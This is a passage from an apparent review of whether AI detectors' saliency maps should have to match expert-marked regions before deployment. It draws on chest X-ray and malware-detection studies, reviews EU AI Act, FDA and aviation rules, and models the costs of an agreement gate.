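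Grad-CAM's hit rate was 29.4% lower than the radiologists' on average and 65.9% lower for lung lesions. Its overlap with the marked regions was 26.6% lower on average, although it was higher than the radiologists' on two findings. A high AUC didn't guarantee a well-placed map. For support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, the AUC was 0.969 but the hit rate was 0.357. Grad-CAM's coarse 14-by-14 grid may partly explain these results, since it did worse on small or elongated shapes.

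The maps also overlapped more with the marks when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285. This may not support using heatmaps as a warning, because the analysis included false alarms, which have no marked region and presumably counted as zero overlap. If false alarms tended to have lower confidence, that alone would produce a positive correlation.

Chapagai and colleagues found a similar gap on the same benchmark in their study of errors at new hospitals. On 520 findings, Grad-CAM had a hit rate of 0.575 for their convolutional network and 0.381 for their vision transformer, while radiologists had a hit rate of 0.888. The comparison somewhat favours the radiologists because they knew which findings were present, whereas the models' scores include findings the models had missed.

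### Heatmaps as a warning at a new hospital

Chapagai and colleagues trained both networks on X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), then tested them on X-rays from the NIH, Stanford and two hospitals in Hanoi. They counted each combination of an X-ray and a possible finding as one decision, which gave 303,768 decisions per model. Between 47% and 66% of flags were wrong, depending on the model and the site, so there were plenty of errors to catch.

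The researchers first built a warning score from two signs of confidence: how far the output was from its cut-off, and how much it changed when they mirrored the X-ray. They fitted this score at NIH, with and without enrichment, which measures how strongly the attributions concentrate in the chest. The table shows how well each measure separated correct flags from wrong ones, as an AUC:

| Site | Model | Enrichment alone | Distance from cut-off alone | Change from adding enrichment to the warning score |
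|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | Convolutional | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.002 |
| NIH | Transformer | 0.524 | 0.660 | +0.000 |
| Stanford | Convolutional | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.009 |
| Stanford | Transformer | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.005 |
| Hanoi | Convolutional | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.023 |
| Hanoi | Transformer | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.002 |

The confidence intervals rule out a gain of more than 0.011 for either model at any site, so the lack of improvement isn't due to a small sample.

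At NIH, after accounting for confidence, flags with more concentrated maps were wrong slightly more often, so the warning score treated concentration as a sign of error. In Hanoi, the convolutional network's correct flags had more concentrated maps than its wrong ones, so adding enrichment made the warning score worse. LIME and SHAP showed the same change between the two sites, so a quirk of Grad-CAM is an unlikely explanation.

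The mix of findings probably explains much of the change. Suppose enrichment is always 1.9 for an enlarged heart and 1.4 for infiltration (a hazy area in the lung), and a model flags each finding 100 times. If 30% of the heart flags and 50% of the infiltration flags are correct, enrichment has an AUC of 0.40, which is worse than chance. If the figures are 70% and 20%, its AUC is 0.75. In both cases, correct and incorrect heart flags have the same enrichment, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

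Something similar seems to have happened in Hanoi. The convolutional network flagged infiltration 195 times, but only 58 X-rays showed it, so at least 70% of those flags were wrong. The infiltration flags had a median enrichment of 1.33, compared with 1.94 for flags of enlarged hearts. Within individual findings, enrichment had a median AUC of only 0.51 at NIH and 0.53 in Hanoi.

Confidence was more useful than enrichment in practice. In Hanoi, 56.6% of the convolutional network's flags were wrong. Keeping only the half with the highest enrichment lowered that to 50.3%, while keeping only the most confident half, those furthest from the cut-off, lowered it to 42.1%. At NIH, choosing by enrichment was slightly worse than keeping every flag.

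When the convolutional network missed a finding, its map was usually *more* concentrated on the chest than when it correctly flagged nothing. The evidence in these misses often fell just short of the cut-off, so the distance from the cut-off was already enough to identify most of them. Enrichment improved the detection of missed findings by 0.024 to 0.052 in three cases, but only after the researchers refitted the warning score with labelled X-rays from the new site. Chapagai and colleagues think a hospital with labelled X-rays would do better to use them to adjust the cut-offs.

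Their results for edema, or fluid in the lungs, show why. At Stanford, the convolutional network flagged only 1 of 121 cases, although its AUC was still 0.83. The cut-off that had worked at NIH was far too high for Stanford. An agreement test before deployment wouldn't have revealed this, because agreement doesn't depend on the cut-off unless missed findings count as zero.

### When a heatmap repeats the score

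For some networks, the heatmap is partly the model's score in another form. Chapagai and colleagues' convolutional network averages each grid of features $A^k$ over its $h \times w$ cells, multiplies each average by a learned weight $\beta_k$, and adds a constant $b$:

$$F = b + \sum_k \beta_k\,\frac{1}{hw}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

A class activation map applies the same weights to each cell before averaging, so the value of a cell is $C_{ij} = \sum_k \beta_k A^k_{ij}$. Adding up the cells gives

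$$\sum_{i,j} C_{ij} = hw\,(F - b)$$

The map's total is therefore the score on a different scale. For this kind of network, Grad-CAM gives the same map, up to a constant factor, with negative values set to zero. The heatmap and the score come from the same features and weights, so a strong heatmap is not separate evidence for a confident flag, though a doctor might treat it that way.

Enrichment, which depends on where the evidence lies, had little to do with whether a flag was right. It could have added information beyond the score, since location can change without changing the score, and enrichment was almost unrelated to confidence among flagged findings. Chapagai and colleagues suggest that a confident false alarm comes from strong apparent evidence of disease, which lies in the chest just as real disease does. The transformer gave much the same result without an averaging step of this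 kind, so the formula can't be the whole explanation.

### What the hospital study leaves open

On the Stanford X-rays, the chest contained an average of 99% of each region that radiologists had marked, but it also contained plenty of healthy tissue that the map for a wrong flag might highlight. A map centred on healthy lung could therefore score the same as one centred on a tumour. The convolutional network's median enrichment was between 1.55 and 1.67 for both correct and wrong flags.

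A finer measure of agreement might predict errors better. For example, software could outline the heart when the model flags an enlarged heart, or the base of the lungs when it flags fluid.

The study also tested individual decisions, so its results don't rule out using agreement to choose between models like detectors A and B.

### Whether people notice unexpected shortcuts

Developers may also inspect saliency maps when deciding whether to deploy a model. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether the maps reveal shortcuts that developers haven't been warned about. They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs, adding a text tag, stripes or a blurred background to the training images of one class. They confirmed each shortcut by adding it to other images. A network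 counted as relying on the tag if this changed more than 85% of the outputs to the tagged class, and as sound if every shortcut changed fewer than 10%.

The researchers then compared each saliency map with an ideal map that highlighted only the tag. On the dog photographs, maps made with plain gradients had a similarity to the ideal map of 0.71 for networks that relied on the tag and 0.76 for networks that ignored it. With integrated gradients, the figures were 0.79 and 0.77. The maps therefore highlighted the tag about equally whether or not the network used it. None of the methods reliably revealed a blurred background.

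They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend deploying a dog-breed classifier. Participants who saw only predictions gave a median rating of 4 to the classifier that relied on a shortcut. Those who also saw saliency maps gave it a 3, and gave the sound classifier a 4. The maps seem to have made people more cautious, but didn't lead them to reject the faulty model.

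Only one group's median fell to 2. The researchers had told its members about possible shortcuts and shown them TCAV, which measures how strongly a model responds to a concept the user names. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, a paper from the same year, is more optimistic. According to its subtitle, some explanations may be effective for detecting unknown spurious correlations.

An agreement requirement relies less on human attention, because any attribution outside the marked region counts against the model even if the evaluator doesn't notice the tag. But the score will also penalise a sound detector if the map highlights tags that the model ignores. The test images must also contain the tag for the map to highlight it.

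### Comparing agreement across models

Few studies have measured both agreement and performance on new data across many models. Bang and colleagues found no correlation between the two for ordinary image classifiers, and Pintore and colleagues' correlation between F1 and agreement came from only eight code detectors, all tested on one dataset. Chapagai and colleagues had only two models, but their results at least show that agreement and AUC can move in opposite directions when a model changes hospitals:

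| Model | New site | AUC at NIH, then at the new site | Hit rate at NIH, then at the new site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | Stanford | 0.857 → 0.824 | 0.487 → 0.541 |
| Convolutional | Hanoi | 0.829 → 0.893 | 0.487 → 0.327 |
| Transformer | Stanford | 0.844 → 0.803 | 0.188 → 0.368 |
| Transformer | Hanoi | 0.817 → 0.886 | 0.188 → 0.224 |

These changes don't show that higher agreement makes a model worse. The hospitals had different mixes of findings, NIH's labels were less reliable, and the Stanford radiologists drew outlines where the others drew boxes. But an evaluator who compared raw hit rates across sites could easily misjudge where a model worked best.

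Viviano, Simpson and colleagues (2019), in *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization*, come closer to answering the question. They trained the same type of network in several ways, using ten random seeds for each. Some of the methods used expert masks to discourage the network from relying on the background. The first experiment used artificial images containing one or two crosses. A box in one corner indicated the correct answer during training but the wrong answer in the test images. The ordinary network learned to use the box and had a test AUC of 0.

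On these images, networks whose maps overlapped more with the crosses generally did better. Networks trained on images with the pixels outside the masks shuffled were an exception. They learned the real task, but their average map still highlighted the box, so requiring agreement before deployment could have rejected a network that worked.

The relationship largely disappeared on real chest X-rays. Viviano and colleagues built two tasks in which the hospital or the angle of the X-ray was linked to disease, and changed that link between training and testing. Training with masks improved performance on the new data, but better performance did not correspond strongly to better-placed attributions. They suggest that the cause of poor performance may not always be confined to one part of the image. For example, a different X-ray machine may change the contrast of the whole image, including the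 lungs. A network could then recognise the hospital from lung tissue alone and still get an excellent agreement score.

This is probably the most relevant evidence so far, and it weakens the case for requiring explanations to match ground truth before deployment. It comes from one type of network and from links the researchers built into the data, so it doesn't rule out that agreement predicts errors under more ordinary differences between hospitals.

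*A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (2022) compares agreement with the results of an intervention test instead of results on new data. The researchers added noise to the main object or the background of photographs and measured how much each model's output degraded. Models whose Grad-CAM maps matched the object weren't always more sensitive to noise in it, and the pattern depended on how agreement was measured.

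Two models with nearly the same AUC can also have different hit rates without any training on marked regions. Wienholt, Kuhl and colleagues (2026), in *MedicalPatchNet*, split each X-ray into 64 patches, had a network score each patch separately, and averaged the scores. Their model had an AUC of 0.907 and a hit rate of 0.485, while a standard network had an AUC of 0.908 and a hit rate of 0.376. The patch model's map is exact, unlike Grad-CAM's, because each patch's score depends only on the pixels in that patch. But the two hit rates come from different explanation methods, and the test X-rays came from the hospital that supplied the training data. Testing both models at other hospitals would show whether the one with the higher hit rate makes fewer errors there.

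Training that targets explanations sometimes improves performance on new data, as Hong and colleagues found with photographs. That doesn't show that, of two detectors trained without that targeting, the one with the higher agreement score would be better.

### A study that could settle it

The study would have to account for accuracy on familiar data. Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line* that models with higher accuracy on familiar data usually have higher accuracy on new data too. If agreement also rises with accuracy on familiar data, it will correlate with accuracy on new data even if it doesn't improve the prediction. The relationship between the two accuracies was weaker for some data, including a set of tissue images from different hospitals, so agreement may be more useful in medicine.

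A study of this size has a precedent. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) describes how Taori and colleagues tested 204 image classifiers under 213 conditions. They found that how well a classifier did on artificially altered images only weakly predicted how well it did on naturally different ones. A study of agreement would therefore need data from real new sites as well as planted shortcuts.

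Researchers could train 20 kinds of detector on data from one source, ten times each. They would choose the explanation method and scoring formula in advance, measure agreement on familiar data, and test every detector on several new sources. For detector $j$, let $P^{\text{old}}_j$ and $P^{\text{new}}_j$ be its performance on familiar and new data, and let $A_j$ be its mean agreement score. They could then fit

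$$P^{\text{new}}_j = c_0 + c_1 P^{\text{old}}_j + c_2 A_j + \text{error}$$

A positive $c_2$ would mean that when two detectors perform equally well on familiar data, the one with higher agreement tends to do better elsewhere. The researchers should check this on detectors and sites they left out of the fit.

Repeating each training run would show how much the agreement score varies by chance. If ten runs of the same design scored between 0.3 and 0.5 but did equally well on new data, a threshold of 0.4 would reject some of them needlessly. Saporta and colleagues' results suggest that this variation could be substantial. For all ten findings, maps from a group of 30 networks overlapped more with the radiologists' marks than maps from the best single network did.

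The researchers would also need to compare runs within each design. Grad-CAM suits convolutional networks better than transformers, so a correlation across designs might only reflect how well Grad-CAM works on each. Testing 200 detectors would make the estimate more precise. With eight, a correlation has to exceed about 0.7 to be statistically significant, while with 200 independent detectors it would only have to exceed 0.14. Repeated runs of one design aren't fully independent, so the actual threshold for 200 detectors would be somewhat higher.

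Detectors trained to raise their agreement scores should form a separate group, because Baniecki and colleagues showed that such training can change heatmaps substantially while barely changing AUC. For security detectors, the new data should include malware or code newer than the training data, and harmful inputs with known shortcuts deliberately removed.

Finally, the researchers could compare agreement with a simpler way of choosing a detector. They could pick one by its agreement score and another by its performance on a few hundred labelled examples from a new site, then test both on the rest of that site's data.

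## What current rules require

Neither the EU's AI Act nor the main US and aviation guidance requires developers to show that a detector's attributions match regions marked by experts. They deal mostly with system performance and what users need to know. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) comes closest to requiring agreement. It asks where a device places its marks on a medical image if the device is meant to mark suspicious areas.

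| Document | Binding? | Whom it covers | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 to 15 | Yes, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Developers of high-risk systems sold in the EU | Information for users, accuracy, resistance to attack |
| FDA device regulations | Yes | Developers of medical devices sold in the US | Safety and performance |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled devices | No | The same developers | Evidence of performance, information for users |
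| EASA guidance on machine learning | No | Companies seeking approval for aviation systems | Information for users and engineers, and its reliability |
| NIST's four principles of explainable AI | No | Anyone who chooses to follow them | Information for users, faithfulness |

### Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act

The AI Act places most duties on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market, and some on the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The law firm Osborne Clarke's marked-up copy of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows that a provider based outside the EU has the same duties if it sells there.

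Article 13 of the EU AI Act, in the European Commission's consolidated text of July 2026, requires a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must describe any ability the system has to help explain its output, but only "where applicable", so a detector without saliency maps could comply.

Article 13 also requires the instructions to be correct. If a provider told doctors that a heatmap showed what the model had relied on, it would presumably need some evidence that the heatmap was faithful. This is an inference from the general duty, since the article includes no test of faithfulness. The provider must also disclose known and foreseeable circumstances that could affect accuracy. If a chest X-ray classifier depended on one hospital's text markers, the provider would have to disclose this, whether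 it learned of it from a saliency map or from a failed trial at another hospital.

Article 14, on human oversight, requires that the people who oversee a high-risk system be able to notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly and resist automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. A provider might offer heatmaps as one tool for interpretation. But Chapagai and colleagues found that the position of a heatmap was close to useless for telling correct flags from wrong ones, so a provider who relied on heatmaps alone would have a weak case for compliance with Article 14.

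Article 15 requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and providers must declare each system's accuracy and the metrics used to measure it. Where appropriate, providers must also protect a system against inputs designed to make it fail. If MalConv were a high-risk system, the attack that changed 58 bytes of a file's DOS header would be a serious problem under this article because an attacker could easily evade the detector. The provider still wouldn't have to show which bytes the detector normally used.

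Shortcuts also matter under the Act's data rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, refers to providers' duty to detect, prevent and correct biases likely to affect health and safety. A dataset whose images of sick and healthy patients come from different hospitals could plausibly contain such a bias. A provider could look for it by comparing where the images came from, without computing any attributions.

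A test of whether explanations match ground truth could still enter EU rules through technical standards. The Commission must encourage benchmarks for accuracy, robustness and "any other relevant performance metrics", and regulators presume that a system complies with the AI Act if it meets the official harmonised standards. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, updated in October 2026, only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, had appeared by then, and the others were still in development.

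### Which detectors count as high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it has a use listed in the Act's Annex III, such as law enforcement or critical infrastructure, or because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. In the second case, according to the European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products*, the product must be covered by EU product legislation listed in Annex I and must need a third-party conformity assessment.

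A chest radiograph classifier will nearly always meet both conditions. Recital 50 of the Act lists medical devices among the products concerned, and the EU's Medical Device Regulation places software that informs diagnosis in classes that require assessment by an outside organization, known as a notified body.

A malware detector sold to companies will probably not be high-risk. The relevant entry in Annex III covers safety components of critical infrastructure, such as electricity and water supply, but according to Recital 55, components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify as safety components. The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives a very similar example, which the Commission treats as outside the high-risk category. The system monitors an electricity company's network traffic, alerts security staff to possible intrusions or malware, and runs independently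 of the equipment that controls the grid.

This isn't quite settled. The example illustrates the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard says such guidelines aren't binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, although the firm expects national regulators to follow the Commission. A recital helps courts interpret a law but can't override its articles. Since July 2026, Article 6 has counted a system as a safety component if its failure would endanger health and safety, and someone could argue that this covers a classifier that misses an attack on a water plant.

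The argument would be stronger if the detector did more than raise alerts. A malware detector that automatically shut down a water company's pumps when it found an infected controller would no longer run independently of the physical equipment, and a false alarm could cut off the water supply. Its developer therefore couldn't safely rely on the Commission's example.

Before the July amendments, a Commission document treated AI-based cybersecurity components in internet-connected devices as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *AI cybersecurity in devices deemed high-risk by European Commission*. The legal blog Inside Privacy suggested that this could affect many or even all AI-based safety components of connected radio equipment. Under the amended Article 6, a product no longer meets the third-party assessment condition if it needs the assessment only because of risks unrelated to health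 and safety. A malware detector in an office router would therefore probably not be high-risk, and ordinary security software for company computers is even less likely to be.

The result can differ for other security detectors. Annex III includes systems that police use to evaluate the reliability of evidence. A forged-image detector sold to police for that purpose could be high-risk, while the same model sold to a newspaper probably wouldn't be.

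### What the postponement changes

The high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026. The amending regulation moved that date to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for regulated products such as medical devices. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), published on 20 November, gives the same dates and stresses that they are fixed, so they won't move automatically if the technical standards are late again.

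The amendments did not change Articles 13 to 15, but those articles may apply less fully to medical devices. By August 2027, the Commission has to specify where existing product law gives equal or better protection, and it can limit the corresponding duties in the AI Act. A developer planning a radiograph classifier for 2028 therefore can't yet know exactly how much of the three articles will apply.

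A provider that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system in the EU before the relevant date can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless, which may matter for public hospitals.

The exemption could discourage developers from fixing shortcuts. Suppose a developer launches a radiograph classifier in 2027 and discovers in 2029 that it relies on text markers. Retraining it on better data might count as a significant design change, and the developer would have to meet all the new requirements. A developer who left the shortcut in place would keep the exemption, but would still have duties under the Medical Device Regulation.

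### The FDA and marks on an image

In the US, a chest radiograph classifier is a medical device, and its developer normally needs the FDA's permission before selling it. Developers usually get permission by showing that the new device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. The regulations for this process are binding, but the FDA's guidance documents are recommendations, so a developer can satisfy the regulations in another way.

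The FDA published its main guidance on AI-enabled devices as a draft in January 2025, so developers should check for a later version before preparing a submission. The draft recommends that developers describe their data and how they established the correct answers, test on data not used in development, and report results for relevant groups of patients. It also covers labelling and monitoring after release. These recommendations could expose a device's reliance on a shortcut if the test data came from new hospitals, but they concern what the device gets right and wrong, and the draft doesn't set a minimum score for how well attributions match ground truth.

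An older FDA guidance comes closer to requiring that explanations match ground truth. It covers computer-assisted detection devices, which mark possible abnormalities on an image for a radiologist to inspect. The developer has to compare those marks with locations that experts have established, and to define what counts as a match, such as how much the two areas overlap. Suppose a patient has a nodule in the right lung and the device marks the left lung. A test of whole images could count this as a success because the patient does have a nodule, while a test of locations would count a missed nodule and a false mark.

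This is a test of the device's output, like the tests of forgery detectors that produce their own maps of suspect pixels. It doesn't show which parts of the image led the device to place the mark. The test does show that a regulator can ask for expert-marked regions and a scoring rule before approving a product, and these are much of what an agreement requirement would need.

US rules also make it harder to show users a saliency map in some products. The FDA's category for triage software, which moves urgent scans up a radiologist's queue, excludes software that marks, highlights or directs attention to a specific location in the original image. Adding a Grad-CAM heatmap to the radiologist's view would probably move the product into a different category, with different evidence to provide. A developer could still compute the heatmaps privately and compare them with radiologists' marks before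 release.

### Aviation guidance and NIST's four principles

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published the second issue of its concept paper on machine learning in 2024. The paper gives guidance to companies seeking EASA's approval to use machine learning in aviation, and covers systems that assist people and systems that work with them as a team. EASA followed it in late 2025 with a proposal for more formal specifications. Neither document was binding when EASA issued it.

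EASA expects explanations for two audiences. Pilots and other users need information they can act on at the right moment, while engineers and investigators need, during development or after an accident, to understand how the system behaves. EASA's definition of explainability requires this information to be reliable as well as understandable, which is closer to faithfulness than anything in Article 13 of the AI Act. Engineers could include an agreement score in their evidence, but EASA doesn't require one.

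Articles 13 to 15 of the AI Act don't apply directly to aircraft systems. Under the amending regulation, the Commission must instead take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI in 2021. A system should explain its outputs, the intended audience should be able to understand the explanations, the explanations should correctly reflect how the system reached its outputs (NIST calls this "explanation accuracy"), and the system should operate only within the conditions it was designed for. The principles are voluntary and aren't specific to detectors.

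The principle of explanation accuracy is essentially faithfulness, and NIST distinguishes it from whether the system's decision was correct. A developer could therefore fully satisfy the principle with a detector that relied only on shortcuts, as long as its explanations showed those shortcuts.

### The two products in December 2026

| | Malware detector for companies | Chest radiograph classifier |
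|---|---|---|
| EU, today | No high-risk duties | Clinical evidence under the Medical Device Regulation, with a notified body's assessment |
| EU, from August 2028 | Probably no change | Articles 13 to 15 as well, unless exempt or limited |
| US, today | No federal approval before sale | FDA permission, based mainly on evidence of safety and performance |
| Must attributions match annotated regions? | No | No, but marks that are part of the output may need checking against expert locations |

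The AI Act already gives both developers a minor duty to help their staff understand AI. Beyond that, the developer of the malware detector has to show regulators very little about how it works. The developer can't advertise deceptively, so it needs evidence for a claim to detect 99% of malware, but results on an ordinary test set with the usual shortcuts might seem sufficient. A corporate customer can demand more in a contract and, for this product, is the only party likely to ask what the detector relies on.

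If both developers privately measured agreement and got a score close to zero, neither would have broken a rule by getting that score. But the radiograph developer would have to investigate, because medical device law requires manufacturers to manage known risks, and possible reliance on text markers is a risk to patients. It would probably edit the markers out of some X-rays and test the classifier at another hospital. The malware developer would have good commercial reasons to run similar tests, but the AI Act's high-risk rules would probably not require it to run them or to tell its customers about the score.

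## Deciding whether to make agreement a condition of deployment

Nobody seems to have published a proposal for a strict agreement threshold. Bang and colleagues come closest, but they don't say what score a deployable model would need. Pintore and colleagues offer their score as a quick estimate of how far to trust a vulnerability detector, mainly to help developers debug it. *Image-Domain Poisson-Perturbation Robustness of NCCT Slice Classification* (2026), a study of brain CT scans, measured how well heatmaps matched lesions on 242 slices but did not use the results to choose a model or set a threshold.

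*Reconciling Privacy and Explainability in High-Stakes* (2024) describes a strict rule that doesn't use a score. A physician receives each X-ray with the model's prediction and an explanation, and must certify both before the patient gets the results. This is feasible in a clinic, but not for a company whose malware detector checks thousands of files an hour. Automated versions seem to be uncommon. *Ethical and Explainable AI in Reusable MLOps Pipelines* (2026) reports that few development pipelines combine fairness checks and explainability in a gate that can block a release.

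### The case for requiring agreement

The case for a requirement has to be put together from people who argue for parts of it:

1. A detector can do well on ordinary tests while relying on a shortcut. Arp and colleagues argue this for security detectors, and Bang and colleagues for image classifiers.
2. Attackers can exploit a weakness in what a detector relies on. Demetrio and colleagues used attributions to find bytes that they could change to evade MalConv.
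3. Analysts need to know which part of an input to act on. Pintore and colleagues argue that developers need the right lines to debug and fix a vulnerability.
4. Agreement scores can reveal a shortcut that nobody suspected. Bang and colleagues consider this their main advantage over tests that require someone to guess the shortcut first.
5. Checking a detector before release costs less than letting it fail. Ding and colleagues note how serious a single missed vulnerability can be, and Pintore and colleagues describe their score as fast to compute.

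Therefore, developers should have to show sufficient agreement before they deploy a detector.

The first two premises have good evidence, but they support checking for shortcuts by any method that works. The third applies only if someone acts on the location the explanation highlights. If a malware scanner simply quarantines a file, nobody needs to know which bytes the explanation highlighted.

The fourth premise is the main reason to prefer agreement to other checks. Bang and colleagues tested it by training a smile detector on photographs in which hair colour almost always indicated whether the person was smiling. The detector was 93.6% accurate on test images with the same bias and 66.2% accurate on balanced ones. Its heatmap never peaked on the mouth, while the heatmap of a model trained on balanced photographs peaked there in 26.3% of images. A developer could have noticed the problem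 from the heatmaps without suspecting hair colour.

A threshold would still have been hard to set. It would have had to be below 26.3% to pass the sound model, a strangely low standard for a detector that is supposed to look at mouths. Almost any threshold that blocked the biased model would also have blocked one of the researchers' three equally accurate smile detectors, a model trained on balanced photographs that relied mostly on the nose.

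As for the fifth premise, the computation takes little time, but producing the marks may take much more. Risse and colleagues needed half an hour per function just to check labels. At that rate, reviewing 1,000 functions would take 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. A company could reuse the marks for many detectors, so the expense may be small compared with a missed attack that costs millions. But nobody has measured how many failures the check would prevent.

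### The case against requiring it

The best-known arguments against requiring explanations come from medicine:

1. Doctors often use treatments that work before anyone knows why. London (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions*, gives the example of aspirin, which doctors prescribed for pain for nearly a century without understanding its mechanism.
2. When people know little about the causes involved, verified accuracy can matter more than an explanation. This is London's main claim.
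3. Requiring explanations from black-box models currently means relying on methods that explain a model after the fact. Babic, Gerke and colleagues (2021), in *Beware explanations from AI in health care*, caution against this.
4. Those methods are unlikely to give reliable support for decisions about individual patients. Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), in *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence*, defend this claim.
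5. Careful validation is a more direct way to find out whether a model is safe and effective. Ghassemi and colleagues recommend testing models both on data from the original source and on outside data.

Therefore, regulators should require evidence that a detector works, and should not require an explanation.

Not all of these arguments apply to an agreement requirement. Ghassemi and colleagues mainly worry about a doctor who uses an explanation to decide about one patient. An agreement score summarises many inputs before release, so their objection is weaker here. However, a biased explanation method could still make a bad detector look sound.

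London's argument also depends on someone having verified the classifier's accuracy in the conditions where people will use it. For a chest X-ray classifier, a trial at the hospital that wants to buy it can provide much of this verification. Verifying a malware detector is harder, because its accuracy on last year's samples may not last once attackers adapt.

But this is a better argument for testing what attackers could change than for requiring agreement. A faithful heatmap may suggest a feature to test, but a high agreement score is little evidence of how a detector will respond to an attack. London also discusses a more demanding idea of explanation, in which an expert system justifies its advice by the principles of its field. Highlighting `strcpy` doesn't do that, because it doesn't show why the copied string might be too long.

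Supporters and critics could therefore agree that shortcuts are dangerous and still disagree about the requirement. The decision should depend on whether an agreement score adds useful information after external validation and intervention tests. The score can sometimes suggest an unsuspected shortcut, but researchers have found little evidence that it predicts performance at new hospitals. The case for the requirement is weaker still because annotations can be incomplete and detectors can be trained to raise their scores. On current evidence, the critics are right to oppose a strict threshold for detectors that only raise an alarm, though this doesn't justify abandoning the measurement altogether.

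### What a gate would do to 1,000 detectors

Like a diagnostic test, an agreement gate can make two kinds of mistake. It can pass a detector that relies on shortcuts, or block a sound one. Suppose 300 of 1,000 candidate detectors rely on shortcuts that will fail in use, and the gate blocks 240 of those (80%) and 280 of the 700 sound detectors (40%). These figures are invented because nobody has measured the real rates.

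| | Rely on shortcuts | Sound | Share relying on shortcuts |
|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 300 | 700 | 30% |
| Blocked | 240 | 280 | 46% |
| Passed | 60 | 420 | 12.5% |

More than half of the blocked detectors are sound, so a developer whose detector fails can reasonably dispute the result. Passing lowers the chance that a detector relies on a shortcut from 30% to 12.5%, which still leaves the buyer at some risk of getting a faulty one.

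Whether the gate is worthwhile depends on the operator's alternative. Let $L$ be the loss from deploying a faulty detector instead of keeping the current system, and $W$ the loss from withholding a sound one. Deploying all 1,000 detectors would cost $300L$, using the gate would cost $60L + 280W$, and deploying none would cost $700W$. Ignoring the cost of running the gate, it is the best of the three options only if

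$$1.17 < \frac{L}{W} < 7$$

Suppose a new detector would save its operator $200,000 a year in analysts' time. A sound one would catch as many attacks as the current system, while a faulty one would miss ten more each year. If $c$ is the cost of a missed attack, then $W$ is $200,000 and $L$ is $10c$ minus the $200,000 saved.

| Cost of one missed attack | $L$ | $L/W$ | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|
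| $30,000 | $100,000 | 0.5 | Deploy without the gate |
| $100,000 | $800,000 | 4 | Use the gate |
| $200,000 | $1,800,000 | 9 | Keep the current system |

The gate is the best option when a missed attack costs between about $43,000 and $160,000. Above that, the gate is too inaccurate to use, because the 60 faulty detectors that pass it cost more than the sound ones save.

Withholding a sound detector can also let attacks through. Suppose a sound detector catches 80 of every 100 attacks, a faulty one catches 30, and the current system catches 50. Deploying the faulty detector lets through 20 more attacks than the current system does, and withholding the sound one lets through 30 more than deploying it would. $L/W$ is then 20/30, or 0.67, regardless of the damage per attack, and the gate does more harm than good. If the current system caught 65 attacks, $L/W$ would be 35/15, or 2.3, and the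 gate would help.

### Four forms of rule

**A strict threshold** makes the most sense for a detector whose output is a location. A forgery detector that marks suspect pixels should mark the right ones, and so should a device that marks possible nodules for a radiologist. The agreement score then measures the product's output directly, so the assessor doesn't have to worry about whether the marks faithfully explain the model.

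LineVul, one of the code models in the vulnerability study, is partly this kind of product. It uses attention from its first layer to show users which lines are vulnerable, so Pintore and colleagues scored that layer. If those lines are wrong, users will look at the wrong code, even if attention doesn't reveal how the model classified it. The threshold should reflect how people use the output. For example, if analysts will check ten lines, the rule could require that the vulnerable line be in the top ten in 80% of cases.

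An assessor of a finished product should also use the product's own cut-off for turning a map into a marked region, because users see only that region. For research, *Systematic Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2025) sensibly combines the overlap scores from many cut-offs instead, arguing that an arbitrary cut-off biases comparisons between explanation methods.

For a detector that only raises an alarm, it is usually better for a low score to trigger an investigation than to block deployment. In the example of 1,000 detectors, suppose the assessor gives the 520 that the gate would have blocked an intervention test that catches 90% of the faulty detectors and wrongly fails 5% of the sound ones.

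| Rule | Intervention tests | Faulty detectors in use | Sound detectors in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict threshold | 0 | 60 | 420 |
| Low score triggers a test | 520 | 84 | 686 |
| Test every detector | 1,000 | 30 | 665 |

Investigating low scores puts 266 more sound detectors into use than a strict threshold, along with 24 more faulty ones. Testing every detector would take 480 more tests than investigating only low scores, but would leave 30 faulty detectors in use instead of 84. If the intervention test takes few resources, the assessor should run it on every detector and use the maps only to help choose what to change.

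**A duty to report the score** would suit a buyer comparing several products, provided that an independent assessor tests them all on the same hidden inputs with the same settings. Otherwise, developers can choose whichever measure favors their product. This could be easy with results like those of the brain CT study, where one of the two image-processing methods produced maps with less overlap at all five noise settings but a higher hit rate at two of them. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin similarly argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) that companies can undermine even a strong legal right to an explanation by providing poor ones, because nobody has clearly defined a viable explanation.

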